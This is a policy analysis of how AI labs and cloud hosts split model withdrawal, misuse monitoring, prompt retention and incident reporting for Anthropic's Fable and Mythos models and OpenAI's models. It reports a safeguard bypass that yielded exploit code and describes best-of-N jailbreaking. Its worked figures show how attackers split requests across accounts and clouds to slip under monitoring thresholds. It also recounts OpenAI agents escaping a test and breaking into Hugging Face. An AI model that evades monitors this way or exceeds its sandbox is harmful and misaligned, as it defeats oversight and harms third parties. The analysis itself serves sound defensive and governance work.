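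Amazon's position was unusual because it owned part of Anthropic, hosted the models, and employed the researchers who had found the problem behind the order. Anthropic says the government acted after learning of a report in which these researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic objected that the finding was minor because, in its tests, many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model it tried could produce the exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. It still worked with the government to train a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

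Access returned in stages, starting on 26 June, when the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but the government could approve its users by name. The controls on both models ended on the evening of 30 June, 18 days after the withdrawal, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on 1 July and promised to restore it on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as quickly as possible.

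Claude Fable 5 was back on Bedrock within hours, though not for every kind of request. A tester in Japan got a reply through a US route at 2:50 am Eastern time on 1 July, according to Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). Attempts through the worldwide route and through another of Bedrock's interfaces failed. An integrator whose product depended on either would have had to wait longer or rewrite its software.

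An order aimed at foreigners cut off everyone because the companies did not know enough about their users. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig concluded that AI developers and their customers should consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. Such checks would be hard to run through an integrator, because a cloud company may know which business holds an account but not who is using that business's chatbot. Better checks would make a narrower withdrawal possible, but would considerably reduce users' privacy.

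The speed of the withdrawal is encouraging, but we can learn little from it about AWS's contract with Anthropic. The request was backed by a government order, so AWS had strong legal and commercial reasons to comply whatever the contract required. It would be a harder test if a lab found a flaw by itself and asked its partner to give up revenue while it investigated. Anthropic is drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to rate the severity of *jailbreaks*, techniques that bypass a model's safeguards. The rating would depend on how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily an attacker could use it and how easily others could find it. A contract could make a high score the trigger for withdrawal, so that the partners would not have to argue about severity during an emergency.

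Anthropic also attaches its own conditions to its strongest models on other companies' clouds. By September 2026 it had a category called Covered Models, and its rules on access, safety review and data retention apply to these models wherever they are sold, according to AWS (2026). This gives Anthropic some say over a cloud-operated service even though the host physically controls the servers, as long as the host enforces the rules.

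### When the partner has a licence

A licence can make it much harder for a lab to withdraw a model. Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models through 2032. If OpenAI decided to withdraw one of them, it could switch off its own service but would need Microsoft's cooperation to stop the copies on Azure and in Copilot. If the US government banned the model, it could order Microsoft directly to stop offering it, and the model would probably disappear as quickly as Fable 5 did.

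The companies have not published the terms that determine whether Microsoft would have to cooperate. A useful withdrawal right would set a deadline in hours and cover any versions that Microsoft had fine-tuned, since stopping the original would leave those running. It would also need to apply while the partners still disagreed about the danger, so that Microsoft could not keep the model running until they settled the dispute.

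## Detecting misuse when a cloud company serves the model

A company that can tell which users are misusing a model can suspend them instead of withdrawing the model from everyone. When a cloud company operates the service, it receives the prompts, but the lab usually knows more about how people might misuse its model. Between June and November 2026, Anthropic and its cloud partners changed the rules three times on who holds the prompts sent to Anthropic's strongest models. They made the last two changes under pressure from customers.

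### From a single prompt to a suspended account

Misuse monitoring has up to five steps:

1. A classifier reads each prompt and answer as it passes and blocks or diverts the risky ones. At launch, Claude Fable 5's classifiers passed such requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.
2. The operator stores prompts and answers for a fixed period.
3. Software searches the stored records for patterns across sessions, days and accounts.
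4. A person reads the flagged records and decides whether the misuse is real.
5. The operator warns the customer, slows its requests or suspends its account.

Microsoft describes these steps in unusual detail for the models it hosts and sells directly on Azure, including OpenAI's. Software looks for signs of repeated abuse and may select a sample of a customer's prompts and answers. Other AI models review the sample first, and Microsoft employees review it if necessary. Employees can open only content that the system flagged or that belongs to a suspicious pattern. After a team manager approves temporary access, they retrieve the content by request number from a secured workstation. For models running in the European Economic Area, the reviewers also work there.

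Some customers can get Microsoft's approval for "modified abuse monitoring", which removes storage and human review. Automated checks may still run on each request as it arrives. If they find severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may restrict the account or ask the customer to turn human review back on.

### Why some misuse needs stored data

Some attacks look harmless when each request is viewed alone. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. Spies and extortionists can also divide a campaign into small tasks that resemble ordinary programming. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent gave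 attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen login details from one session to the next.

Keeping a record of past requests can make attackers much easier to detect. Suppose, for illustration, that a sensitive classifier flags 1% of harmless requests and 5% of an attacker's. Blocking every flagged request would annoy ordinary customers and still let through 95% of the attacker's requests. But if the operator counts flags over 400 requests for each account, a harmless account averages about 4 and an attacker's about 20. An alarm set at 12 flags would detect about 98% of such attackers and wrongly flag fewer than one in 1,000 harmless accounts.

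The attacker can respond by spreading the 400 requests over 40 accounts, ten per account. An alarm at 3 marks would keep false alarms rare, but it would catch only about 1% of the attacker's accounts. The operator first has to connect the accounts, for example through a shared payment card or similar wording.

The operator could count marks without keeping any text. Labs already do something similar. Anthropic, for example, keeps the results of its safety classifiers even under its zero-retention agreements. The operator needs the text to compare the wording of prompts, or to search old requests for a technique that was unknown when they came in. The text also helps sort out false alarms. Among 100,000 accounts, ten of them attackers, the alarm at 12 marks would flag more than 80 harmless accounts along with the ten attackers. Somebody should look at what those accounts asked before suspending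 them. The case for keeping prompts is therefore stronger for investigating suspicious accounts than for detecting them.

### The June rule

InfoQ reports that for every model offered on Bedrock before June 2026, prompts and answers stayed within AWS's systems and the company that made the model never saw them. A bank or hospital that already trusted AWS with its data could therefore use Claude without sharing that data with Anthropic.

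On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and began requiring that all prompts and outputs be kept for 30 days on every platform that offered the models. The rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. It applies only to what Anthropic calls Covered Models. By November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six, which were versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. Older Claude models kept their existing terms.

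On Bedrock, a customer chooses a retention mode, which sets the most storage and sharing it will permit. Each model has a minimum, and Bedrock blocks the request if the customer's mode is below it. In June the choices, as AWS documented them, were:

- `none`: AWS stores nothing.
- `default`: AWS follows the model's own policy and may store data for safety purposes, but the model's maker doesn't receive it.
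- `provider_data_share`: AWS may store the data and share it with the model's maker.

Fable 5 worked only with the last of these. In its launch post, AWS told customers that Anthropic required both data retention and human review, and that their data would leave AWS's "data and security boundary" once they opted in. A US government order took the model offline three days later, but the dispute over data continued after service resumed.

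### The customers' objections

Under European data protection law, a company that handles personal data for another is a processor, and another company that the processor brings in is a sub-processor. Chris Farris of the research firm Securosis argued that Anthropic had become a sub-processor with access to Bedrock customers' prompts. Those customers would have to amend contracts, update their published lists of sub-processors and reconsider the legal basis for every task they gave the model.

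Farris also worried about the CLOUD Act, which lets US authorities demand data that American companies hold abroad. The Act already applied to Amazon, which is also an American company, and this weakens the objection. But Anthropic's rule did increase the exposure, because a company that had kept no prompts would now have 30 days of them that authorities could demand.

Health data raised a contractual problem because American law requires a hospital to sign a special agreement with any company that handles patient records for it. One Bedrock user quoted by InfoQ had such an agreement with AWS and asked how to get one with Anthropic. A German user called the rule a "deal breaker".

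Farris was angriest about the lack of warning. The sharing setting launched with the model, and anyone with a suitable access key could turn it on for a whole account with one command. Administrators could use an AWS control to forbid the setting across their organisation, but according to Farris, the guidance on using that control wasn't published at launch. AWS also recorded the change in a different activity log from the one many security tools monitored. Farris accepted that customers are responsible for their own settings, but blamed AWS for giving them no time to prepare. This objection seems right whatever one thinks of retention, since AWS could have published the control a week earlier without revealing much about the model.

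Microsoft resold Fable 5 but may have had doubts about it. Mentat's *Zero, with an asterisk* (2026) reports that Microsoft told its employees on 10 June not to use the model for work. Mentat is a little-known site, so the report needs confirmation, but the reaction would match that of other large companies.

Anthropic replied that it kept the data for safety purposes and did not train models on it. By default, no Anthropic employee can read a retained conversation. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for instance after an automated flag, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic automatically deletes the data after 30 days unless the system has flagged the content or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

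These controls make abuse of the data less likely, but they do not solve the contractual problem. If a law firm has promised clients not to give their documents to another vendor, sharing them breaks that promise however careful the vendor is. Anthropic later acknowledged this problem in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, which explains that adding a data vendor can require a business to notify all its customers and revise its contracts.

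### AWS takes over the review

The arrangement on Bedrock changed during the summer. On 5 July, a tester still used `provider_data_share` to reach Fable 5 through one of Bedrock's interfaces, according to Classmethod's *I Found That Claude Fable 5 Can Now Be Called*. Classmethod's *Claude Fable 5.1 Is Now Available on Amazon Bedrock* reports that on 1 September, the day Fable 5.1 launched, a tester replaced that setting with a new one, `aws_review`. Under `aws_review`, AWS stores the prompts and answers, and its staff may read them.

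At about the same time, AWS removed a sentence about transferring customers' content to Anthropic from its contract. The sentence was in the 21 August version but not the 2 September one, according to ConductAtlas' *AWS Service Terms* (2026). ConductAtlas is an automated tracker, and its summary still describes customers' content as going to Anthropic, so only its comparison of the two versions is useful here. AWS probably announced the change between those dates, though it may have changed its practice earlier.

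By late November, AWS said explicitly that Anthropic doesn't receive or review the content. AWS keeps it for up to 30 days because Anthropic makes human review a condition of access. AWS's documentation lists this requirement only for the three Fable models. The old sharing mode still exists, but AWS no longer shares data under it. A customer that chose this mode in June and never changed it has still given AWS permission to share its data, which could matter if AWS resumed sharing. AWS recommends switching from the old mode.

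It is unclear whether Anthropic ever received prompts from Bedrock. In June, AWS wrote that it shared them with Anthropic, while Anthropic wrote on its support page that the retained data was inside AWS. Farris suggested that both could be true if Anthropic's software and reviewers read the data where AWS stored it. The companies' current documents also differ slightly on the retention period. Anthropic requires *at least* 30 days on every platform, while AWS keeps prompts for *up to* 30 days.

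The move to AWS addresses the main legal complaint by removing the new sub-processor from Bedrock. It does not restore the old promise for Fable, because AWS employees may now read prompts that AWS might otherwise never have stored. It can also complicate data location, because if a customer lets Bedrock route requests between regions, AWS stores the retained text in whichever region processed the request.

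Neither company's launch announcement explains why AWS took over the review. The most likely reason is that customers already had contracts with AWS, so its staff could do the work without customers having to add a vendor. The reasons for the wider retreat are clearer. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* presents the model as a response to feedback on price, data retention and safeguards, and Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* also attributes the change to customer pushback. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that businesses supply most of Anthropic's revenue and that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

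Competition added to the pressure. On 19 August, OpenAI previewed a monitoring system that would preserve zero retention, and Axios contrasted the two labs' policies in its headline, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The next day, according to Popular AI's *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (2026), Reuters reported that Anthropic planned to let business customers hold the required logs themselves. Anthropic could hardly have designed such a system in a day, so OpenAI's preview probably did not cause the change, though it may have affected when Anthropic announced it.

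### Logs in the customer's own account

Anthropic announced that system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September, after working on the design with more than 100 customers and with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Bonifacic (2026) reported on 23 November, in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, that business customers could begin using EFS in late November.

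Under EFS, prompts and answers are stored in the customer's own cloud account. The customer can encrypt them with its own keys and decides which of its employees have access. Automated software scans a moving window of recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, or activity that suggests a stolen password. It can also detect an AI agent that has gone beyond its instructions and broken into a database.

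When the software finds possible misuse, it creates a report called a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team receives the report, examines the underlying records and decides what happened. According to Pogorelec, neither Anthropic staff nor cloud company staff can read the content. Anthropic charges nothing for the system, but the customer pays its cloud provider for the storage.

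Many customers had asked for their own staff to do the reading. Regulated businesses have rules about who may see privileged legal documents, non-public financial information or drug safety reports, and their staff already have the necessary training and clearance. A bank's security team is also more likely than an outsider to know whether an odd request came from an authorised test.

But the arrangement relies on the customer's honesty. It suits cases of stolen accounts or misbehaving agents, because the customer wants to stop both. If the customer is running a fraud, the Safety Case alerts the fraudsters that they have been detected. An employee who receives the alerts could also suppress one about their own activity. Anthropic reduces the risk of fraudulent customers by limiting EFS to eligible organisations, but checking a company reveals little about each of its employees.

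Anthropic also lets eligible customers use the Fable models with zero retention for a limited time, until they can move to EFS. The exemption covers applications for their own internal business. Integrators cannot automatically pass it on, but Anthropic has agreed terms under which certain products built on Claude may offer it to their own eligible business customers. Anthropic's real-time classifiers and usage policy still apply, and Anthropic may withdraw the exemption, for instance in response to misuse.

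This temporary exemption is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's argument for the June rule. It had said that checking requests one at a time misses the most sophisticated misuse, and it cited thefts of business customers' passwords as a reason for monitoring over time. It then gave up that monitoring for up to several months for some large businesses, whose accounts are attractive to thieves. Known companies are probably less likely than anonymous users to attack anyone themselves, so the exemption may be a reasonable risk. But it suggests that the 30-day record was less necessary than Anthropic implied in June, or that losing customers had become the bigger worry.

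OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, handles alerts differently. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity. A dishonest customer therefore cannot hide an alert from OpenAI, which can use this information to decide whether to restrict the account. A customer who disagrees can choose to share the underlying text. However, OpenAI may restrict an account without having read that text, and a customer with confidential records may have to disclose some of them to contest the decision. As an exception, OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse for human review, because the law requires it to report them.

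### The other clouds

On Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic runs the inference and is the data processor, so it receives customers' prompts even though the computers are in Azure. Microsoft offers these customers zero retention for sensitive work, but not by default for Covered Models. A customer with zero retention has to open a separate Azure subscription to use those models. According to InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry*, automatic safeguards can send flagged content to Anthropic's reviewers, so the text can leave Azure. When Claude became generally available on Foundry, it had no European data zone. One consultant said a big Dutch bank did not allow its staff to use Anthropic's models through Foundry for this reason.

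Google's platform is closer to Bedrock. Anthropic says that retained data stays in Google Cloud, and Google operates EFS for the models it manages. It is less clear whose employees read flagged prompts when a customer does not use EFS, but by analogy with Bedrock, they are probably Google's.

The same cloud company can therefore monitor one lab's models for misuse but not another's. Microsoft stores and reviews prompts to OpenAI's models on Azure, and OpenAI receives none of them. A customer who switches from an OpenAI model to Claude within Foundry keeps the same login and bill, but a different company watches for misuse.

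OpenAI (2026) noted on 1 December that its models had been on Bedrock for less than six months. Under AWS's general rules, AWS may store prompts if a model's policy requires it, but OpenAI doesn't receive them. AWS says its staff review content only when a model's maker requires it, and in late November its list of such models included only Claude. On that evidence, nobody at either company routinely reads flagged prompts to OpenAI's models on Bedrock. That would be a significant gap for models with specialised hacking skills, such as GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI has just begun offering to eligible AWS customers. AWS may have set separate conditions for that model.

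The suspension column in the table below is partly inferred from who runs each service. Either company may also have contractual rights to ask the other to act.

| Service | Stores prompts | Reads flagged content | Can suspend a user | Can grant an exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable on Anthropic's own platform | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Fable on Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic; AWS, by closing the AWS account | Anthropic |
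| Fable on Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic; Microsoft, by closing the Azure account | Anthropic |
| Fable on Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS | AWS, in coordination with Anthropic |
| Fable on Google Cloud | Google | Probably Google | Google | Google and Anthropic |
| Fable with EFS, on any supported platform | Customer | Customer | The company that runs the service | Anthropic and the cloud company decide who is eligible for EFS |
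| OpenAI models on Azure | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| OpenAI models on Bedrock | AWS, where the model requires it | Apparently nobody | AWS | AWS, in coordination with OpenAI |

### What the lab can see

A lab that runs the service and keeps the logs can compare accounts, read flagged conversations and search a month of old traffic when it learns of a new attack. It can then train its real-time classifier on what attackers tried. Anthropic doesn't have this access on Bedrock. It can test the model itself and learn from its other customers, but it depends on AWS to tell it when a Bedrock user has found a way around the safeguards. Amazon's researchers found such a method in June, so AWS can be a capable source of warnings, but Anthropic cannot tell from outside whether it is hearing about every case.

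EFS restricts human access to customer data more than software access. On Anthropic's own platform, Anthropic's software can search the customer's logs, but no Anthropic employee can read them. On Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company runs the detection software and the data never leaves its systems. AWS and Anthropic built EFS together, so Anthropic presumably influences what the software looks for. But if the software misses an attack on either cloud, Anthropic may have no records showing why.

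Nobody sees an attacker's activity across all the clouds. Suppose the attacker in the earlier example splits the 400 requests equally among four platforms, so each sees 100. Setting each platform's alarm at 6 marks keeps false alarms as rare as before. Each platform has about a 38% chance of catching the attacker, compared with 98% for one company that saw everything. The chance that at least one of them notices is still about 86%, but the attacker can continue on the other three unless the first platform to notice warns them.

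Sharing prompts would close this gap most thoroughly, but it is also the option customers most dislike. The platforms could get much of the benefit by exchanging details of suspended accounts, such as payment information and network addresses, and a short description of the misuse technique. The lab is well placed to coordinate this because it already deals with every platform that sells its model. Privacy rules would apply here too, since these details can identify people. A customer wrongly suspended on one cloud could also end up suspended on the others.

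The lab may come to see even less of how its model is used. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) announced on 2 December that customers in regulated industries can run Claude inside their own data centres, on AWS equipment. This appeals to them because it keeps sensitive work under their own control, but that control also makes it hard for anyone else to check the work for misuse.

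### When the reviewer also sells the service

AWS earns money from every request that Bedrock answers. If its reviewers suspend a large customer, AWS loses that revenue and may endanger the customer's much larger spending on storage and computing. Amazon also owns part of Anthropic, so it also profits that way when Claude sells well. AWS therefore has a financial reason to give important accounts the benefit of the doubt and grant exemptions freely, in addition to the money it can save by hiring few reviewers. These incentives aren't evidence that AWS reviews carelessly, and it also has strong reasons to keep criminals off its systems.

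The partners may end up with too little review even when they could both gain from more. Suppose, using invented figures, that a thorough review team costs AWS $5 million a year more than a minimal one, and prevents harm that would have cost AWS $3 million, Anthropic $4 million and outsiders $20 million. AWS saves money by keeping the minimal team, even though the extra $5 million would save the two partners $7 million between them. Anthropic could offer AWS $3 million towards the thorough team, which would leave both better off. But it would be foolish to pay unless it could check that AWS had done the work, and review quality is a standard example of noncontractible quality, which a contract can't specify well enough to enforce.

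Returning the review to the lab would not remove the conflict, because Anthropic also earns money from heavy users. Anthropic does have more to lose than Amazon from a scandal involving its most capable model, since Claude is only one of Amazon's thousands of products. But Anthropic also competes with many integrators, a conflict that AWS mostly lacks. Cognition and Factory, for example, sell AI coding agents, as Anthropic does with Claude Code. Both endorsed EFS when Anthropic announced it, citing the protection of customers' data and not competition. Still, a company has an obvious reason not to let a rival's staff read its prompts, and Bedrock's customers thought a neutral host was part of what they were buying.

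Exemptions deserve as much attention as reviews, because a customer with zero retention has no stored text to review. In October, AWS told customers that Anthropic managed eligibility for zero retention on Claude and to contact their Anthropic representative. By late November, AWS was directing them to their AWS account team or AWS Support and had tied the exemption to EFS. Anthropic still takes part in the decision, but a customer's first contact may now be someone whose job is to keep that customer's business. It would be safer if a team with no sales targets made the decision and told the lab how many exemptions it had granted and to what kinds of customers.

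Anthropic could also measure the quality of AWS's review directly. With AWS's consent, it could open Bedrock accounts that look like any other customer's and stage attacks through them, some in a single session and others spread over weeks and many accounts. It could then record how many attacks AWS caught and how long that took. A contract can set a minimum standard for these results, which it can't do for diligence in general, and the tests wouldn't require either company to see real customers' prompts. An independent auditor could run the same tests on Anthropic's own service, which AWS has no reason to monitor and no one outside Anthropic checks. Reviewers might learn to recognise the staged attacks, so the testers would have to keep changing them.

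## Reporting incidents across company boundaries

A cloud reviewer who confirms dangerous misuse can suspend the account, but others may also need to know. The lab may have to fix the model, other platforms may be serving the same flawed version, and the law may require a report to a government. That legal duty falls on the company that developed the model or sells the finished product, which on a cloud-operated service is often not the company that saw the incident.

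### From the first sign to the official report

Suppose an attacker uses an integrator's coding agent to break into a hospital's network. The agent runs on a lab's model, which a cloud company serves. The cloud company's reviewer reads the flagged prompts and confirms the attack, but may not learn that a patient died when the hospital's systems failed. The hospital knows about the death but probably doesn't know that the attacker used AI. The integrator knows who held the account. The lab could work out how the attacker got past the safeguards, but it has no reason to investigate until one of the others reports the attack.

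Somebody must then judge how serious the event is under the law. Legal definitions depend on deaths, financial damage and how much the model contributed, which the cloud company's reviewers can rarely learn from prompts. If a contract requires the company to report "critical safety incidents", its reviewers must therefore make a judgment they rarely have the information to make. The contract would work better if it listed events they can see, such as a successful intrusion into someone else's network, and left the legal classification to the lab, which has to file the report anyway.

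Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many hands" problem. They argue that duties that rely on provider disclosure do not solve it, and that AI agents widen the gaps in what each company knows.

### What the laws require

California's law is *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. New York's is the RAISE Act, which legislators rewrote through the State Senate's *S. 8828*. The governor signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

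The EU AI Act has separate incident-reporting rules for models and finished systems. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets specific deadlines in days. The code is voluntary, but Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed it. *Article 73* of the Act sets the deadlines for high-risk systems.

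| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developer, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so |
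| EU code, for models | Model provider, to the EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | The provider becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| EU Article 73, for high-risk systems | System provider, to the national market surveillance authority | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | The provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident |

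In both states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. None of the four deadlines is counted from the event itself.

California and New York define a critical safety incident in the same way. It is any of the following:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
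- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury; or
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

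Most misuse that a cloud reviewer finds will fall far below this standard. The hospital attack probably would not qualify in either state, because a person directed it and one patient died. The theft of a model's weights from a cloud partner's data centre would not qualify either if nobody was hurt. Under the EU code, the lab would have five days to report the stolen weights as a serious cybersecurity breach. It would have ten days to report the patient's death, or less if the attack also counted as a serious cybersecurity breach or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

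### Does a cloud partner have to report?

None of these rules requires a company to report an incident merely because it hosts another company's model. The state laws apply only to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and they require each developer to report incidents involving "its" models. Amazon, Google or Microsoft might qualify because of models it trained itself, but on the natural reading it would not have to report an incident involving Claude. Fine-tuning a lab's model would apparently not create that duty unless the partner itself used more than 10²⁶ operations.

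A cloud company can still report voluntarily, since both states accept reports from the public. However, officials only have to review reports from developers.

In the EU, a cloud company that sells a high-risk product under its own name is normally the product's provider and must report incidents under Article 73. One death could then require the provider to report to a national authority and the lab to report to the AI Office. A company that only hosted the model would not have to file either report.

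It is unclear how far Article 73 applies today. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* lists the article's reporting duties as in force since 2 August 2026. But the EU's amending regulation delayed the rules that define high-risk systems, so the duty to report may formally exist before any system clearly falls under it. The amendment also postponed a deployer's duty to tell the provider about a serious incident, so the provider may not receive the information it needs to report.

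Once that duty applies, a deployer that cannot reach the provider will have to report the incident itself. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that, under the Commission's draft guidance, a provider would count as unreachable if it did not answer within 24 hours. The draft does not cover the separate duty on general-purpose models, so it provides no similar fallback when a cloud company cannot reach a lab.

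The American penalties are small for companies of this size. California can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026. A public lawsuit by a state attorney general would probably worry a lab more than the fine. California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, so such a contract could remove the duty to report.

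### How a notice period delays the official report

Suppose a cloud reviewer confirms a serious event on day 0, and the contract gives the cloud company 24 hours, 72 hours or ten days to tell the lab. The cloud company takes all of that time. The lab first learns of the event from the notice, then takes the full time each rule allows to file its report. The table shows the day on which the authority receives the report, assuming the event qualifies under each rule.

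| Legal deadline | 24-hour notice | 72-hour notice | 10-day notice | If the clock started on day 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York, imminent danger: 24 hours | Day 2 | Day 4 | Day 11 | Day 1 |
| EU code, critical infrastructure: 2 days | Day 3 | Day 5 | Day 12 | Day 2 |
| New York, other incidents: 72 hours | Day 4 | Day 6 | Day 13 | Day 3 |
| EU code, cybersecurity breach: 5 days | Day 6 | Day 8 | Day 15 | Day 5 |
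| EU code, death: 10 days | Day 11 | Day 13 | Day 20 | Day 10 |
| California, other incidents: 15 days | Day 16 | Day 18 | Day 25 | Day 15 |
| EU code, other serious harm: 15 days | Day 16 | Day 18 | Day 25 | Day 15 |

Every report in the three notice columns is on time, because the legal deadline is counted from when the lab learns of the incident. If a partner has ten days to notify the lab, New York officials could lawfully hear about an incident as late as day 13. They would have heard by day 3 if the lab had discovered it first. A lab that wants more time before it must report therefore has a reason to accept slow notice from its partner.

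If the deadlines ran from day 0, a lab notified after ten days would have time left only under the two 15-day rules. A lab notified after 72 hours would have no time left under New York's rule and would already have missed the EU's two-day deadline. A lab notified after 24 hours could meet every deadline except the one for imminent danger, which would require a phone call within an hour or two.

Under New York's wording, a lab cannot delay its report by declining to reach a formal conclusion, because the reporting period also starts once it has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident occurred. But those facts still have to reach the lab. A regulator might argue that what a cloud partner knows counts as known to the lab, since the law often treats an agent's knowledge as that of the company it acts for. AWS reviews flagged Fable traffic because Anthropic requires human review, which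 lends that argument some support, but neither state's law settles the question.

Article 73 is more ambiguous. Its reporting period can start when the deployer, "where applicable", becomes aware of the incident. This could mean that a hospital's knowledge starts the period for the company that sold it the system, or that the deployer's knowledge matters only when the deployer has to file the report itself. An integrator would be wise to plan for the first, broader reading and require its customers to report incidents to it within a day.

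Evidence can also be lost when notice comes late. The code requires a final report within 60 days of resolving an incident, including the prompts that led to the harm and any safeguards that failed. AWS keeps Fable prompts for up to 30 days, so if an attack lasted three weeks and AWS informed Anthropic ten days after confirming it, the earliest prompts could already be gone. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* warns in its recitals that information is often scattered and may be lost before a provider learns of an incident. Signatories must keep incident records for at least five years, but they cannot keep logs they never received. A contract should therefore require the cloud company to preserve the relevant logs as soon as its reviewer confirms an event.

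### Who told whom about the Hugging Face break-in

A lab can also have warning signs on its own systems without understanding them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The chronology below combines OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and Willison's timeline in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

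| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious network activity. The on-call staff let the test continue. |
| 5 July | A second alert leads OpenAI to discover that someone has taken over an internal software server. It takes the server offline. |
| 6 July | OpenAI tells JFrog, which makes the server's software, about the flaw that the agents used. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. |
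| 16 July | Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion itself, announces it without knowing which model was responsible. It has also told law enforcement. OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about the attack, unaware of its own role. |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own systems and investigates. |
| 20 July | OpenAI asks for help revoking stolen Hugging Face credentials and learns that Hugging Face has already revoked them. It realises that its agents were probably responsible and informs Hugging Face. |
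| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly. |

Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI did. OpenAI notified it a week after the break-in ended and 23 days after the first alert in the table. A stricter duty to notify Hugging Face would not have helped much before 19 July, because OpenAI did not yet know it had anything to report. OpenAI had told JFrog about the software flaw within a day of finding the compromised server, but it was much slower to recognise what its agents were doing. It admits that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the agents' communication with one another.

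### What partners promise to tell each other

Published terms mainly cover data breaches. European data protection law requires a processor to tell its customer about a personal data breach "without undue delay", and the customer then generally has 72 hours to inform the regulator. Companies repeat this duty in their data-processing agreements. The law defines a breach as a security failure that destroys, loses, alters or exposes personal data.

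That definition would cover a leak of customers' prompts, but not a new jailbreak that worked on every customer's version or a model that explained how to make a nerve agent, because neither exposes personal data. If a thief used a stolen password to run attacks through a company's account, the clause would apply only if the thief also reached personal data. A lab could therefore fulfil a data-processing agreement without ever telling an integrator that the lab's safeguards had failed.

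Under its policy for Covered Models, Anthropic promises breach notification for retained data, in line with each customer's agreement and Anthropic's Data Processing Addendum, but makes no similar promise about dangerous behaviour by the model. AWS's *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock* applies the company's usual shared responsibility split to incidents. One of its examples is an intruder who logs in from a new location and removes a customer's safety filters. The page does not explain what happens if the model misbehaves without an intruder, or when AWS should contact the model's developer.

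The private contracts may well require more than the published terms. Anthropic would have little reason to insist on human review at AWS if it never learned what the reviewers found. But neither company has published a term that requires AWS to report the findings to Anthropic, so an integrator can't assume that one exists.

The EU code encourages these agreements but does not require them. Its signatories recognise the importance of cooperating with licensees and downstream companies, which may include agreements to share information about risks. They also promise to tell downstream companies, users and others about any direct channels for reporting incidents. These channels are useful, but they do not oblige a cloud company to report incidents.

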